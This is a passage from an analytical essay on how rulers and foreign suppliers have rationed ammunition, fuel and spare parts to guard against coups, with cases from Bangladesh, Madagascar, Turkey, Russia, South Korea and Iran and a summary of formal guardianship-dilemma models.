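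Mascarenhas reports that Rashid then asked Brigadier Khalid Musharraf, the chief of the general staff, for tank ammunition and found him very willing to provide it. According to The Business Standard, Farook went to brigade headquarters around midday and revealed that his tanks had no gun ammunition. Nobody arrested him, and the army ordered shells for him from the depot, which Junaid places at Rajendrapur. Jamil later wrote that the order came from Shafiullah, but Shafiullah said Musharraf had acted without his permission.

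Control of the shells therefore held during the coup but failed within hours afterward, when the officers with authority over the ammunition released it to the winners. The tanks had been nearly harmless for a short period, but the people who could have taken advantage of this either did not know or did not want to act. Mujib's secrecy probably made this worse, because a Rakkhi Bahini commander who knew for certain that the tanks had no shells would have had much less reason to fear them.

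#### The same tanks in November

Less than three months later, on 3 November, the infantry did move. Musharraf and Jamil turned against the majors, who were living in the presidential palace under a president they had installed. Farook had eight tanks at the palace, eight at the old racecourse and twelve more in the cantonment. The tanks presumably had shells by then. Jamil's infantry took the airport and parts of the city and approached the palace, though Mascarenhas notes that they kept a safe distance from the tanks. Two fighter jets made threatening passes overhead.

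Nobody opened fire, and after hours of telephone calls and shuttling envoys, the majors agreed to leave. They flew to Bangkok that evening. Junaid writes that the tank crews tore off their uniforms and ran away when they heard that the infantry was coming, whereas Mascarenhas describes some of them weeping and begging the majors to stay. Besides fearing the infantry, the majors were under pressure because their men had murdered four political leaders in the city jail during the night. Once the news began to spread among officials, Rashid stopped talking of a fight to the death.

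The infantry had stayed in barracks when the tanks had no ammunition, yet it came out in November, when the tanks were probably loaded. The difference was that it now had commanders who wanted to fight, a plan and air support. Ammunition seems to have mattered much less to the outcome in Dhaka than whether anyone ordered the infantry to act.

### Custodians who took sides: Madagascar, 2009 and 2025

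In Madagascar, a support unit twice helped decide who would rule. CAPSAT, the army's corps for personnel and support services, is based in the capital, Antananarivo. In March 2009, after weeks of deadly protests against President Marc Ravalomanana, its soldiers mutinied and refused to help put the protests down. One of its colonels took over as head of the armed forces. Ravalomanana resigned on 17 March and handed power to a group of senior officers, who passed it to his rival, Andry Rajoelina.

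Rajoelina lost power to the same unit sixteen years later. In October 2025, during youth-led protests over water and power cuts, CAPSAT soldiers urged the security forces not to shoot and escorted demonstrators into the city centre. The next day they claimed command of the armed forces. Rajoelina left the country, parliament impeached him on 14 October, and Colonel Michael Randrianirina, a CAPSAT officer, announced that the military was taking power. Randrianirina became president three days later.

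A support corps can threaten a ruler even though its job is to run services, not to fight. CAPSAT had soldiers, weapons and a camp in the capital, and the combat units were unwilling to fight it on the president's behalf. It is unclear how much CAPSAT's role in supply contributed, because its refusal to shoot and its place in the capital could explain both outcomes even if it had controlled no ammunition or fuel. Madagascar therefore shows that a custodian of supplies can decide who rules, but it isn't good evidence that CAPSAT did so by cutting them off.

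### Fuel from another base: Turkey, July 2016

During the Turkish coup attempt of 15 and 16 July 2016, rebel ground units seized Istanbul's main airport, the general staff headquarters in Ankara and major bridges over the Bosphorus, while air force units bombed government buildings (Kozak, Pavlik and Cafarella, *Failed Coup Attempt in Turkey*, 2016). The rebels had their headquarters at Akinci, an air base northwest of Ankara. Fighter jets burn a lot of fuel at low altitude, so a government that could close Akinci's fuel store or runway might expect the rebel jets to be out of the air within a few hours.

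The rebels got round this by refuelling in the air. TRT World's *F-16s were aerially refueled 20 times during the failed coup*, a radar-based report from Turkey's state broadcaster, describes three tankers that took off from Incirlik, a base in the south of the country, and refuelled F-16s at least twenty times. The first flew from 21:45 to 05:28 and the second from 21:50 to 06:03, so each could supply jets for most of the night. A timeline from the Turkish Foreign Ministry puts the bombing of parliament at 02:42, when both tankers were in the air.

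The times also suggest that the plotters had arranged their fuel in advance. The Aviationist's *All the details about the air ops and aerial battle over Turkey* (2016), a reconstruction based partly on aircraft transponder signals, starts its account of the night with a call from Akinci's controllers to Ankara's civilian airport shortly after 22:00. Two of the tankers were already in the air by then.

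The tankers' commander appears to have sided with the rebels. Yeni Şafak, a pro-government newspaper, reported that Brigadier General Bekir Ercan Van, who commanded the tanker base at Incirlik, ordered the three aircraft into the air and ignored an order meant to stop the coup. *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016) describes the Turkish commander walking across the tarmac to beg the Americans at the base for asylum. They refused, and the authorities arrested him and other officers at the base, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top officers at Incirlik Air Base arrested in Turkey coup attempt* (2016).

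Most of the evidence about the tankers comes from the Turkish government or media close to it, and after the coup attempt officials had good reason to make the plot look widespread. WGBH's *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations* (2017) cautioned that evidence against personnel at Incirlik was scarce. Daily Sabah (2017), another pro-government paper, described a defence ministry report that called the tankers' involvement only likely. Still, the radar account gives precise times, and The Aviationist also lists tankers among the aircraft involved that night. The refuelling probably happened, but the number of contacts and each officer's guilt are less certain.

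Incirlik lost its electricity that night, too late to affect the jets already flying, because a tanker had already taken off to refuel them. The base kept operating on backup generators until its power returned the following Friday.

Turkey shows how a force can get around supply controls at its own base by drawing on another base. But a tanker can only refuel a jet in flight, not rearm it, and the jets eventually had to land. The government's forces secured Akinci at 20:02 on 16 July. Turkey does not test a long-standing restriction like the Saudi one, because nobody had rationed the rebels' fuel beforehand.

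By then the coup had failed on the ground. RFE/RL showed crowds in the streets climbing on tanks as the attempt collapsed. Fuel kept the rebel aircraft over Ankara for hours, but much of the military had stayed loyal or stayed out.

### Seizing the stores

#### Delhi, 1857

Guards who expect to lose a store can destroy it. On 11 May 1857 rebel soldiers from Meerut, a garrison town about 65 kilometres away, reached Delhi, where the British kept one of the largest arsenals in northern India. Lieutenant George Willoughby and eight other British men defended the magazine inside the city for several hours. Most of the Indian staff abandoned them. When the attackers got over the walls, the defenders blew up the magazine.

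The explosion denied the rebels a great deal of ammunition, but the British had moved most of their gunpowder to another magazine outside the city walls, and the rebels captured it. They also recovered guns and shot from the ruins. They held Delhi until September, when the British brought up heavy siege guns and took the city by assault.

If a store is destroyed rather than locked, guards who later change their minds cannot reopen it. Farook's tanks received shells on the afternoon after the coup, which could not have happened if someone had blown the shells up. But the government loses the ammunition too, and the men on the spot have to decide within hours whether the situation is bad enough to justify that. At Delhi, the men at one magazine destroyed it in time, but the rebels still got what they needed from another.

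#### Russia, June 2023

The Wagner Group, a private army that fought for Russia in Ukraine, mutinied after months of public complaints about ammunition. In February 2023 its head, Yevgeny Prigozhin, accused the defence minister and the chief of the general staff of withholding shells from his men at Bakhmut, a city in eastern Ukraine. The ministry denied it. In May Prigozhin filmed himself among the bodies of his fighters, shouting for ammunition, and threatened to withdraw from the city.

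It isn't clear that the ministry was rationing Wagner out of fear. Russia's whole army was using shells faster than it could replace them, which could also explain a shortage at Bakhmut. Prigozhin also had reasons to exaggerate, since a lack of shells excused his heavy losses and discredited his rivals. Comparing Wagner's supplies with those of loyal units nearby would require reliable delivery figures, which neither side has published. The ministry made a clearer attempt to control Wagner in June, when it ordered volunteer formations to sign contracts with it by 1 July, but Prigozhin refused.

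On 24 June Prigozhin's men took over the headquarters of the Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don, from which Russia was directing much of the war. Another column drove north towards Moscow and shot down several helicopters and a command aircraft. It came within about 200 kilometres of the capital before Prigozhin agreed to turn back that evening, in a deal brokered by the president of Belarus.

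Wagner could march on Moscow without whatever supplies the defence ministry had withheld. A siege uses thousands of artillery shells, while a column on a motorway needs fuel, small arms and some anti-aircraft missiles, which Wagner had in its forward stock. When Wagner disarmed in July, the ministry reported collecting more than 2,500 tonnes of ammunition and about 20,000 small arms from it. The ministry may have inflated the figures, but even a fraction of that amount would have been ample for one day's march with little fighting.

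Taking Rostov also put the mutineers in the city through which Russia supplied much of its army in Ukraine. If the mutiny had lasted, they could have used the supplies there or threatened to withhold them from the front. They left within a day, so nobody learned how much the headquarters and its supplies would have helped them. The authorities dug up roads ahead of the column, and an oil depot at Voronezh, on the route, caught fire while a military helicopter was operating nearby. Some observers thought the helicopter's crew was trying to deny Wagner fuel, but the cause of the fire remains uncertain. Prigozhin stopped because he accepted an offer and no large part of the army had joined him. There is no good evidence that his vehicles were about to run out of fuel.

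Prigozhin's complaints about the ammunition shortage may have done more harm than the shortage itself. Wagner's fighters had a grievance against the people who controlled their supplies, and Prigozhin used it for months to turn them against the defence ministry. The Moroccan officers whose ammunition the king took away in 1972 had a similar grievance.

### When the government's side runs short: Iraq, 1991

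A shortage can also threaten the troops who are putting down a rebellion. In March 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, Kurds in the north and Arabs in the south rose against Saddam Hussein. MERIP's *Why the Uprisings Failed* (1992) says the rebels had startling success for two weeks, overthrowing the administration in the towns and leaving local garrisons in disarray. The government had crushed them by the end of the month.

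*An Iraqi General Defects* (Baram, 1995) reports that General Wafiq al-Samarra'i said, after defecting in December 1994, that the army had only a few days' worth of light ammunition left towards the end of the uprising. If he was right, another week of fighting might have left the regime's infantry with almost no ammunition, and the rebels came much closer to winning than anyone outside the army could see.

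There are reasons to be careful with Samarra'i's account. Baram, a historian of Iraq, calls the general's record on Iraqi arms and arms production "uneven". Samarra'i described the industry as making light ammunition again when American intelligence had already reported that it was assembling tanks and producing some artillery and short-range missiles. Frontline's *Oral history* introduces him as the head of military intelligence, but Baram says he was one of its most senior officers, not its chief, and specialised in the Iranian army. In the Frontline interview, he estimates that 180,000 Iraqi soldiers died in the Gulf War but adds that the figure includes deserters, which makes it close to useless as a count of the dead.

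Samarra'i also had a motive for saying that the regime nearly ran out of bullets. He wanted the United Nations to keep its sanctions on Iraq, which he argued were holding ammunition production below its pre-war level, and the story supported that case. It may still be true. An army that had just lost a war and abandoned large amounts of equipment could well have been short of ammunition, and a senior intelligence officer might have heard about it.

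Even if true, the claim covers only light ammunition. The government also used tanks, artillery and helicopters against the rebels, and a force with those can keep fighting for some time after rifle ammunition becomes scarce. Whether the ammunition would have lasted only "a few days" also depended on how fast the troops were firing, which had probably begun to fall as the rebellion collapsed. The regime won before its ammunition ran out. To stop it through supply alone, the rebels would have had to hold on until its stocks were gone, and they could not have known when that would happen.

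### Ammunition held back by officers: South Korea, December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which could cancel the declaration. This was an attempted self-coup, so no outside custodian could withhold the army's ammunition from the president. Any restraint had to come from him or from the people carrying out his orders.

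Most of the soldiers at the Assembly did not have live rounds in their weapons. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, told members of parliament within days that he had instructed his units not to issue live ammunition to individual soldiers. He also said he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out of the chamber, and he repeated his account of the order before the Constitutional Court in February 2025. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified there that he had received a similar order and had told troops who were following to stop before crossing the bridge to the Assembly.

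The ammunition was close by, though. Prosecutors calculated that the units involved had drawn more than 50,000 live rounds that night. Troops took much of this with them in bulk or left it in vehicles. The commanders had decided not to hand the rounds out to the men, but they could have reversed that decision in minutes.

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the restraint. Kwak was facing prosecution when he gave evidence, so he had an interest in presenting himself as the man who prevented bloodshed. Yoon claimed the credit himself, arguing that he had sent only a small number of troops and had never intended them to use force. In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life imprisonment. One mitigating factor it cited was that there had been hardly any cases of soldiers carrying live ammunition or using direct violence.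 The court record therefore supports the claim that the soldiers mostly went without live rounds more strongly than it supports any one person's explanation.

Lack of ammunition did not stop the soldiers from breaking windows to enter the National Assembly building, and a few hundred trained men could have pulled lawmakers from their seats without firing a shot. But staff barricaded the corridors, crowds blocked the gates, and many soldiers moved slowly. About two and a half hours after Yoon's announcement, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote because citizens resisted and soldiers and police acted passively.

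Keeping the rifles unloaded probably mattered most in the crush at the doors, where one frightened soldier might otherwise have started a massacre. It also let the officers obey the order to deploy while making the deployment less dangerous. The ammunition stayed in its boxes because the officers did not want to use it or had no orders to. No lock or outside guard would have stopped them if they had decided otherwise.

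## Armies whose supplies came from a foreign power

A ruler who locks up his army's ammunition has to trust the people who control it. In Dhaka in 1975, the officers who controlled the shells gave them to the plotters. When an army's supplies come from abroad, another government controls them, and plotters can't easily recruit that government. South Korea is the closest thing to a test of how much such a supplier can prevent. Three times in 26 years, its leaders or generals planned to use the army without the consent of the United States, its main supplier. The first plan was to invade the North, and the other two were to seize power at home.

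### South Korea, 1953 and 1954

In the spring of 1953 the United States was close to an armistice with China and North Korea that would leave Korea divided. President Syngman Rhee of South Korea opposed it and threatened to fight on alone, so American generals had to plan for the possibility that he would restart the war. Rhee's army took its orders and nearly all its supplies from the United Nations Command, an American-led headquarters.

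Lieutenant General Maxwell Taylor, who commanded the American Eighth Army in Korea, drew up *Outline Plan Everready* on 4 May 1953 (Taylor, 1953). The plan covered South Korean troops who stopped responding to orders, a government and army that acted independently, and open hostility. As soon as troops stopped responding, Taylor's staff would begin to reduce supplies in the forward areas. He could then warn disobedient units that they would get supplies only if they complied, stop their fuel and munitions, and move South Korean ammunition into American installations. Loyal units would draw on American depots instead.

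Besides controlling supplies, Taylor listed replacing disloyal commanders, arresting leaders, grounding the South Korean air force and cutting communications between rebel units and their government. He had eight divisions to carry out these measures, seven of them American, plus any South Korean troops who still obeyed him.

General Mark Clark, the head of the United Nations Command, sent similar instructions to his army, naval and air commanders in June. Clark (1953) told the commanders to use them for planning only, unless he personally ordered otherwise, and noted that no accepted intelligence indicated a break with the South Koreans. Ten days later Rhee released about 27,000 prisoners of war whose fate was a central issue in the armistice talks.

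Officials in Washington then suggested a bluff. Kyes (1953), the deputy secretary of defense, passed on the idea of quietly consolidating depots, guarding them more heavily and shipping excess supplies to Japan, so that Rhee would think the Americans were leaving, although they did not intend to. Clark (1953) replied that he had been rushing supplies into Korea to have full stocks on the day of the armistice, partly to equip new South Korean divisions. He said sending them back would be "quite a reversal of trend", but promised to consider it. The supplies might tempt Rhee to attack, but his army would also need them if the Chinese attacked first.

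#### Three days or a week

*Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action of the Republic of Korea*, an American intelligence estimate of October 1953 published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, put the South Korean army at about 580,000 men in 17 infantry divisions, short of artillery, vehicles and specialists. The analysts thought this army could keep up an all-out attack for about three days, or somewhat longer if it seized the United Nations Command's supply dumps.

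The second figure comes from Taylor, at a June 1954 meeting that a State Department official recorded in *Debriefing of General Maxwell Taylor* (Treumann, 1954). Taylor said the army was on "the lowest possible supply level", which meant six or seven days of supplies. He mentioned this while discussing whether Rhee might act alone, so the limit was fairly clearly meant to keep Rhee from doing so.

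The two figures could refer to stocks of similar size. If an all-out attack doubled the normal rate of use, six or seven days of supply would last three to three and a half days. The comparison is rough because the figures are eight months apart and the intelligence analysts were judging what the army could do, which also depended on its trucks, guns and losses. Neither figure separates ammunition from fuel, so it isn't clear which would have run out first.

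It is also unclear when the restriction began. Clark's instructions of June 1953 were only for planning, but a year later Taylor described the low supply level as existing practice. The evidence that the Americans restricted supplies is still much better than the evidence for Morocco or Haiti, because it comes from secret papers by the people who ran the supply system. They had little reason to mislead one another about it.

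#### Depots within reach

The South Koreans would have run short of supplies while fighting next to American depots that held much more. In *U.S. Courses of Action in Korea* (October 1953, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*), the National Security Council's planning staff reasoned that a South Korean assault might be short and end when supplies ran out, but only if the Communist forces were content to repel it and the South Koreans did not launch major attacks on the American troops guarding the supplies. A South Korean corps facing defeat for lack of ammunition would have had a strong reason to take it by force.

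The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, agreed in *United States Courses of Action in Korea* (1953, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*) that an unsupported South Korean offensive would soon halt and that the South Koreans might try to seize supplies. But they did not want to fight Rhee's army to stop the offensive. If large-scale fighting broke out, they advised using force against the South Koreans only as needed to protect United Nations troops.

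The local commanders prepared a harsher response. *Revised plan Ever Ready*, Scott's State Department summary from the same month, lists withdrawing all logistical support, taking control of transport and electric power, and bombing selected South Korean ammunition points. The Eighth Army commander would use these measures mainly if the South Koreans became openly hostile. Bombing would have destroyed the ammunition before anyone could seize it, as the British tried to do at Delhi in 1857, but it would also have meant attacking an ally's army in view of Chinese troops across the line.

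US officials preferred to stop an attack before it began. In a telegram of 31 October, they told General John Hull, Clark's successor, that they wanted to learn early of any order from Rhee to attack and keep it from reaching Rhee's commanders (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1953). To do this, they were willing to consider martial law and the detention of key South Koreans.

#### Whether the limit restrained Rhee

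Rhee did not attack, but the supply limit was only one possible reason. In an October 1953 cable, printed in the *Korea* volume of Foreign Relations of the United States, Hull described an hour alone with him. Rhee said that if the coming political conference failed to unify Korea, he would insist on advancing to the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border, alone if necessary. Hull told him this would be national suicide, because he had no chance while the Chinese army was in North Korea. Even with full depots, Rhee would have faced that army without American air power.

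The Americans also threatened to end economic aid. *Behind the Storm*, Hyun's dissertation on American defence policy in Korea, describes how Vice President Richard Nixon carried the warning to Seoul in November 1953 and returned with Rhee's promise to inform President Eisenhower before acting alone. Rhee gave that notice in a letter in March 1954. He offered to have Koreans do all the fighting, but asked for arms, ammunition, other supplies, and air and naval cover. Eisenhower refused by letter nine days later. In a cable sent between the two letters, General Hull had concluded that Rhee knew he would lose if he fought alone and was really bargaining for more American commitments (Hull, 1954).

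Rhee's request shows that he understood how much he depended on American supplies. *Note by the Executive Secretary*, a later National Security Council paper in Foreign Relations of the United States, judges that Korean leaders would have continued or reopened the war if American officials had not kept reminding them that they would get no logistical support. This is the best evidence that control of supplies worked, though it comes from the government that gave the reminders.

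The threat worked partly through Rhee's generals. In September 1954 Hull reported that the South Korean army staff was planning an attack on Rhee's orders (Hull 1954). This did not worry him much as long as the senior commanders were realistic about its chances, and he and Taylor told them that the United States would not support it. Three days later, in *Matters of Concern to the Far East Command with Respect to Korea* (Hull 1954), he recalled that the senior generals had already talked Rhee out of an all-out offensive by convincing him that it could only fail. Taylor thought that training the South Koreans in logistics helped, because it taught their officers how hard it would be to fight alone.

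The limit made it much harder for Rhee to conquer the North but hardly affected his ability to start a war. He did not need to win alone if he could drag the Americans in, and three days of fighting could be enough to do that. Intelligence analysts thought in October 1953 that his decision whether to attack would depend mainly on his chance of involving them, and that even a slight chance might tempt him. In September 1954 Hull thought the most likely plan was a small action or staged incident meant to pull American troops into the war, which would need very little ammunition.

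The limit did not last, because it depended on the presence of American troops. Hull warned in September that as they left, the South Koreans would have to take over more of their own supply and would become more capable of attacking. *Progress Report on NSC 170/1 Korea* (Staats, 1954), sent to the National Security Council in December, confirmed that it was "no longer practical" to restrict supplies and ammunition as drastically as before. By then the Americans had other assurances, as South Korea had agreed in November to leave its forces under the United Nations Command's operational control. The same agreement provided up to $700 million in economic and military aid for the year. With fewer American troops in Korea, Rhee also had less chance of drawing them into a war.

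### The same army in 1961 and 1979

Before dawn on 16 May 1961, Major General Park Chung Hee sent about 3,500 soldiers and marines into Seoul. Military police fired on them at the Han River bridge but could not hold it, and by morning the rebels had taken the radio station and the main government buildings. The South Korean army depended on American aid for most of its equipment and supplies, and an American general, Carter Magruder, had operational command of it.

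Magruder publicly backed the elected government and wanted to use South Korean troops against the rebels. President Yun Posun refused, fearing a civil war that North Korea could exploit. Prime Minister Chang Myon, who had been hiding in a convent, came out and resigned on 18 May. The coup had taken a little over two days, most of it spent waiting to see whether anyone would resist.

Stopping supplies on the first morning would have made little difference, because the rebels had driven a short distance and fired very little. Even a week's stock was far more than they needed. They were less than one per cent of an army of about 600,000, and an embargo on the whole army would also have hit the divisions facing North Korea, most of which had taken no part in the coup. Taylor's 1953 plan avoided this by cutting off disobedient units one at a time, but that is slow and requires knowing which units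 are disobedient.

The second coup was faster, taking some ten hours. On the evening of 12 December 1979, seven weeks after Park's assassination, Major General Chun Doo-hwan, who ran the military's security service, had the army's chief of staff arrested without the president's approval. Paratroopers and armoured units joined him, and Major General Roh Tae-woo pulled troops of his 9th Division away from the front. They did not ask General John Wickham, the American who headed the combined command, for permission. The defence minister took refuge in the American headquarters, where Wickham advised against moving loyal troops before daylight. By then Chun's men had taken the defence ministry and army headquarters, and the president approved the arrest at about five in the morning.

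By 1979 South Korea was making its own rifles and ammunition, which are what a coup uses, and it depended on the United States more for aircraft and spare parts. Washington could still have put pressure on Chun by withholding aircraft and parts in the months after his coup. It postponed annual defence talks in 1980 but kept sending military supplies, because weakening his army would also have weakened the defence against North Korea. A foreign supplier with troops in the country thus faces its own form of the guardianship dilemma.

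The two coups differ from the 1954 case in two ways. Rhee talked openly about attacking for more than a year, which gave the Americans time to restrict stocks, warn his generals and write plans, while Park and Chun gave them almost no time. The Americans had also stopped keeping the army so short of supplies before either coup, so neither one directly tested a week's limit. But a stricter limit would probably not have helped, since even an army with one day's ammunition could have done what Chun's troops did that night.

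### Iran's F-14s

Complex aircraft need parts that few besides the supplier can make, so the supplier has more control over them than over trucks and rifles. In the 1970s the Shah of Iran ordered 80 F-14 Tomcats, American fighters with a powerful radar and long-range Phoenix missiles. Before the 1979 revolution, the United States delivered 79 of the aircraft and about 280 of the more than 700 missiles he had ordered. In November 1979, after Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage, President Jimmy Carter stopped shipments of military parts to Iran.

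Only Iran and the United States flew the F-14, so Iran could not get spares from a friendly air force. When Iraq invaded in September 1980, Iran still had enough working F-14s to use them in combat and as airborne radar posts, although many Western analysts had expected the fleet to become useless quickly. In the summer of 1984 the Pentagon estimated that 15 to 20 could fly. If 20 was right and all 79 had been flyable in 1979, the flyable fleet had shrunk by about a quarter each year.

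Even that estimate may have been too low, because in February 1985 Iran flew 25 F-14s over Tehran in one formation. Later histories that draw on interviews with Iranian airmen also argue that Western analysts kept underestimating the fleet. The figures remain uncertain decades later. *Combat Aircraft* credited Iran with 44 F-14s in 2009, *Aviation Week* estimated 19 operational in 2013, and FlightGlobal put 28 in service in 2014. These numbers don't necessarily contradict one another, because an air force can own aircraft that don't fly, and an aircraft that flies in a parade may have a broken radar or no usable missiles.

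The decline had other causes besides the missing parts. American technicians had left during the revolution, the new government purged and imprisoned many of the Shah's airmen, and the war with Iraq destroyed or wore out aircraft. Even with full stores of parts, an air force with too few mechanics would have lost much of its strength.

Iran kept part of the fleet flying mainly by taking working parts from some aircraft to repair others. A large fleet therefore holds a reserve of parts that an embargo cannot cut off, but each repair depletes it. Iran also bought parts on the black market. In 1985 American authorities broke up a ring that was stealing F-14 parts from the U.S. Navy's own stores. The Navy flew the F-14 until 2006, so parts kept moving through a large supply system where they could be stolen at many points. After retiring its last F-14s, the United States stopped selling surplus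 parts for them and shredded many of the airframes.

Local manufacture filled some of the remaining gaps. Iranian engineers learned to overhaul the aircraft and make some components, and they eventually produced a missile, the Fakour-90, to replace the ageing Phoenix. Iran still had F-14s in June 2025, more than 45 years after the embargo began, when Israel bombed some of them on the ground. The embargo clearly reduced Iran's air power within a few years, but it did not ground the fleet in time to decide a battle in 1980.

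### The dispute over the F-35

Buyers of the F-35, a newer American fighter, need regular software updates and mission data files as well as spare parts. The mission data files help the aircraft recognise the radars and weapons it may meet, and most foreign users get them from laboratories in the United States. Spare parts come from a shared international pool that the American programme office manages.

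In March 2025 the United States paused arms deliveries and intelligence for Ukraine for about a week, and European politicians began asking whether it could also ground their F-35s. Much of the debate was about a supposed "kill switch" that could disable the jets remotely. The F-35 Joint Program Office denied that one existed and said its agreements gave all users what they needed to operate and maintain the aircraft. The Swiss defence ministry also ruled out remote blocking and said Switzerland would not need permission to use its jets in its own defence. General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defence, said that the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, but that it relied on parts circulating among the user countries.

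These denials do not address what would happen if Washington stopped sending supplies. Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, cited the risk of limits on use, maintenance and components as a reason to hesitate over the F-35. Canada ordered a review of its plan to buy 88. Spain ruled out the aircraft that August in favour of European fighters. Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, was less worried in February 2026. He argued that the Americans needed European-made parts too, and that the F-35 would remain better than other fighters even without updates. He also suggested that users could change the software without American consent, but nobody has publicly shown that a buyer could keep a fleet flying that way.

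No buyer has yet lost American support for F-35s it was already flying. Washington expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019, before Turkey had taken any of its jets home. Israel is a partial test of withholding parts. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop sending F-35 parts to Israel from a warehouse in the Netherlands. Israel kept flying its F-35s, including against Iran in June 2025, because it could still get parts elsewhere. Britain continued to supply the shared pool of parts, arguing that it could not keep its parts from Israel without disrupting the programme for everyone. One European partner therefore has little power over another user's fleet, but the United States has far more because it manages the pool.

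A full American cut-off would probably start to weaken a foreign F-35 force quite soon, because parts are short even in normal times. The U.S. Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that in March 2023 only about 55 per cent of American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions, and that more than 10,000 components were waiting for repair. A foreign air force would first use its own spares and then strip parts from some aircraft to repair others, as Iran did. A small fleet would have fewer aircraft to strip, so it might run down faster. Outdated mission data would become a problem more gradually, as enemies introduced new radars or changed their signals.

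If a government's own pilots joined a coup, the United States could not help it that night by withholding supplies. Jets that already had fuel, weapons and working parts could still fly, and they might not need replacement parts until the coup was over. Losing those supplies would hurt the pilots much more if they had to fight a civil war for a year.

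## What models and statistics say about weakening an army

Rulers who kept an army short of supplies usually also purged it, split it up and spied on it, so case histories can't isolate the effect of the shortage. A formal model can vary an army's resources and hold everything else fixed, and a statistical study can compare enough countries to allow for some of the other differences between them. Scholars have mostly used both methods to study an army's overall strength, not its ammunition, but their results bear on the belief behind rationing that a weaker army is safer for the ruler.

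### A ruler, a general and an enemy

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, reduce the problem to a two-player game between a ruler and a general. The ruler first chooses a general of competence $\theta$ and gives him military resources $m$. The general gets a benefit $b$ from her rule, on a scale where 0 means death or prison and 1 means ruling the country himself. He then stays loyal or attempts a coup, which lowers his payoff by $c$ whether or not it works. Finally, an enemy of strength $T$, either a foreign army or rebels at home, attacks whoever is in power.

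The chance of winning any fight depends on the two sides' resources. A general beats an opponent with resources $n$ with probability

$$p = \frac{\theta m}{\theta m + n}$$

The ruler's own guards have resources of 1, so a general with competence of 1 and resources of 4 wins a coup four times in five.

A loyal general has to win only one fight, against the enemy, to keep his benefit $b$. A rebel has to beat the guards and then the enemy. Comparing what he can expect from each choice shows that he stays loyal as long as

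$$\frac{\theta m}{\theta m + T}\left(\frac{\theta m}{\theta m + 1} - b\right) \le c$$

The fraction outside the brackets is the general's chance of beating the enemy. The brackets contain his gain from trying to seize power, which is his chance of succeeding minus the benefit he already has. A stronger enemy makes the left side smaller, because power is worth less to a general who will probably lose it to an invader. So a strong enemy makes the general more loyal, whereas the usual view of the guardianship dilemma is that rulers are in most danger when a threat forces them to build up the army.

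Suppose the general has competence 1, a benefit of 0.5 and a coup cost of 0.15. The table shows whether he stays loyal at each of two levels of resources and, if he does, his chance of beating the enemy.

| Resources | Weak enemy ($T = 1$) | Strong enemy ($T = 6$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Loyal, 67 per cent | Loyal, 25 per cent |
| 4 | Attempts a coup | Loyal, 40 per cent |

If the ruler knows how strong the enemy is, she can always avoid a coup, though she may have to leave the army weaker than she would like. In this example, she can give the general up to about 2.5 against the weak enemy and just under 5 against the strong one.

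The ruler risks defeat or a coup when the general knows the enemy's strength and she doesn't, which is common because armies specialise in studying enemies. If she guesses that the enemy is weak and gives the general 2, he stays loyal but will probably lose if the enemy is strong. If she guesses that the enemy is strong and gives him 4, he overthrows her if it turns out to be weak. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups come from uncertainty about the threat, not from the threat itself.

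This result depends on the enemy attacking the new government as readily as the old one. In his doctoral dissertation, *Protecting the State*, McMahon (2015) accepts that officers have less reason to stay loyal if they are less likely to face the threat after a coup. For example, plotters who expect to make peace with the rebels have only the palace guards to worry about.

### Ammunition as a resource that can move quickly

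The model combines everything the ruler gives the general into a single quantity, so applying it to ammunition and fuel is an inference. A ruler can grant or withdraw ammunition and fuel more quickly than tanks. The ruler in the example could therefore keep her general at 2 in quiet times and raise him to 4 when a strong enemy appeared, avoiding both bad outcomes.

To do this she needs to learn about the enemy in time, and from someone other than the general. If he reports an invasion and asks for the shells, she still has to guess whether he is telling the truth. Rationing should therefore work better against a threat everyone can see, such as an army massing on the border, than against one that only military intelligence has reported.

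Taking supplies back can also reduce the general's goodwill toward the ruler, as it apparently did in Morocco in 1972. Suppose the ruler in the example faces the weak enemy and cuts the general's resources from 2.4 to 2. If the insult lowers the general's benefit from 0.5 to 0.4, the general becomes disloyal, even though his chance of winning a coup has fallen. The model also leaves out the risk that the general attempts a coup before he loses his shells.

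### Armies that cost too much and armies that desert

Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, also model a government choosing how much to spend on an army that might overthrow it. In McMahon and Slantchev's summary of the theory, if a society is divided enough over public spending, its ruler can't credibly promise wages that would keep a full-sized army loyal, so the best response is to keep a smaller one. This avoids a coup but leaves the state weaker. McMahon and Slantchev object that the theory can't explain why coups happen, since none ever occur in it. Their own model also has no coups until they add uncertainty about the enemy.

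Besley and Robinson's result gives more support to the idea that weakening an army reduces the risk of a coup. Locking up ammunition might weaken an army without shrinking it, but it would not address the soldiers' pay.

Both theories are about armies that might replace the ruler, but an army can also bring him down by failing to defend him. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) lets the military be disloyal either by staging a coup or by declining to fend off a popular uprising or a rebellion. He argues that the threat of a coup is not the main reason dictators fear competent armies. In an earlier paper, *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, the dictator chooses between a personally loyal army and a professional one, and the army then represses the opposition, seizes power or lets outsiders take over.

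Control of ammunition can't prevent desertion, because soldiers don't need ammunition to refuse to shoot. The troops who helped bring down Madagascar's president in 2009 began by refusing to put down protests. A shortage might make desertion easier by giving officers a respectable excuse for staying in barracks. A ruler who fears a mass uprising more than a coup therefore has a reason to keep his troops well supplied.

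### Armies with more armoured vehicles attempt fewer coups

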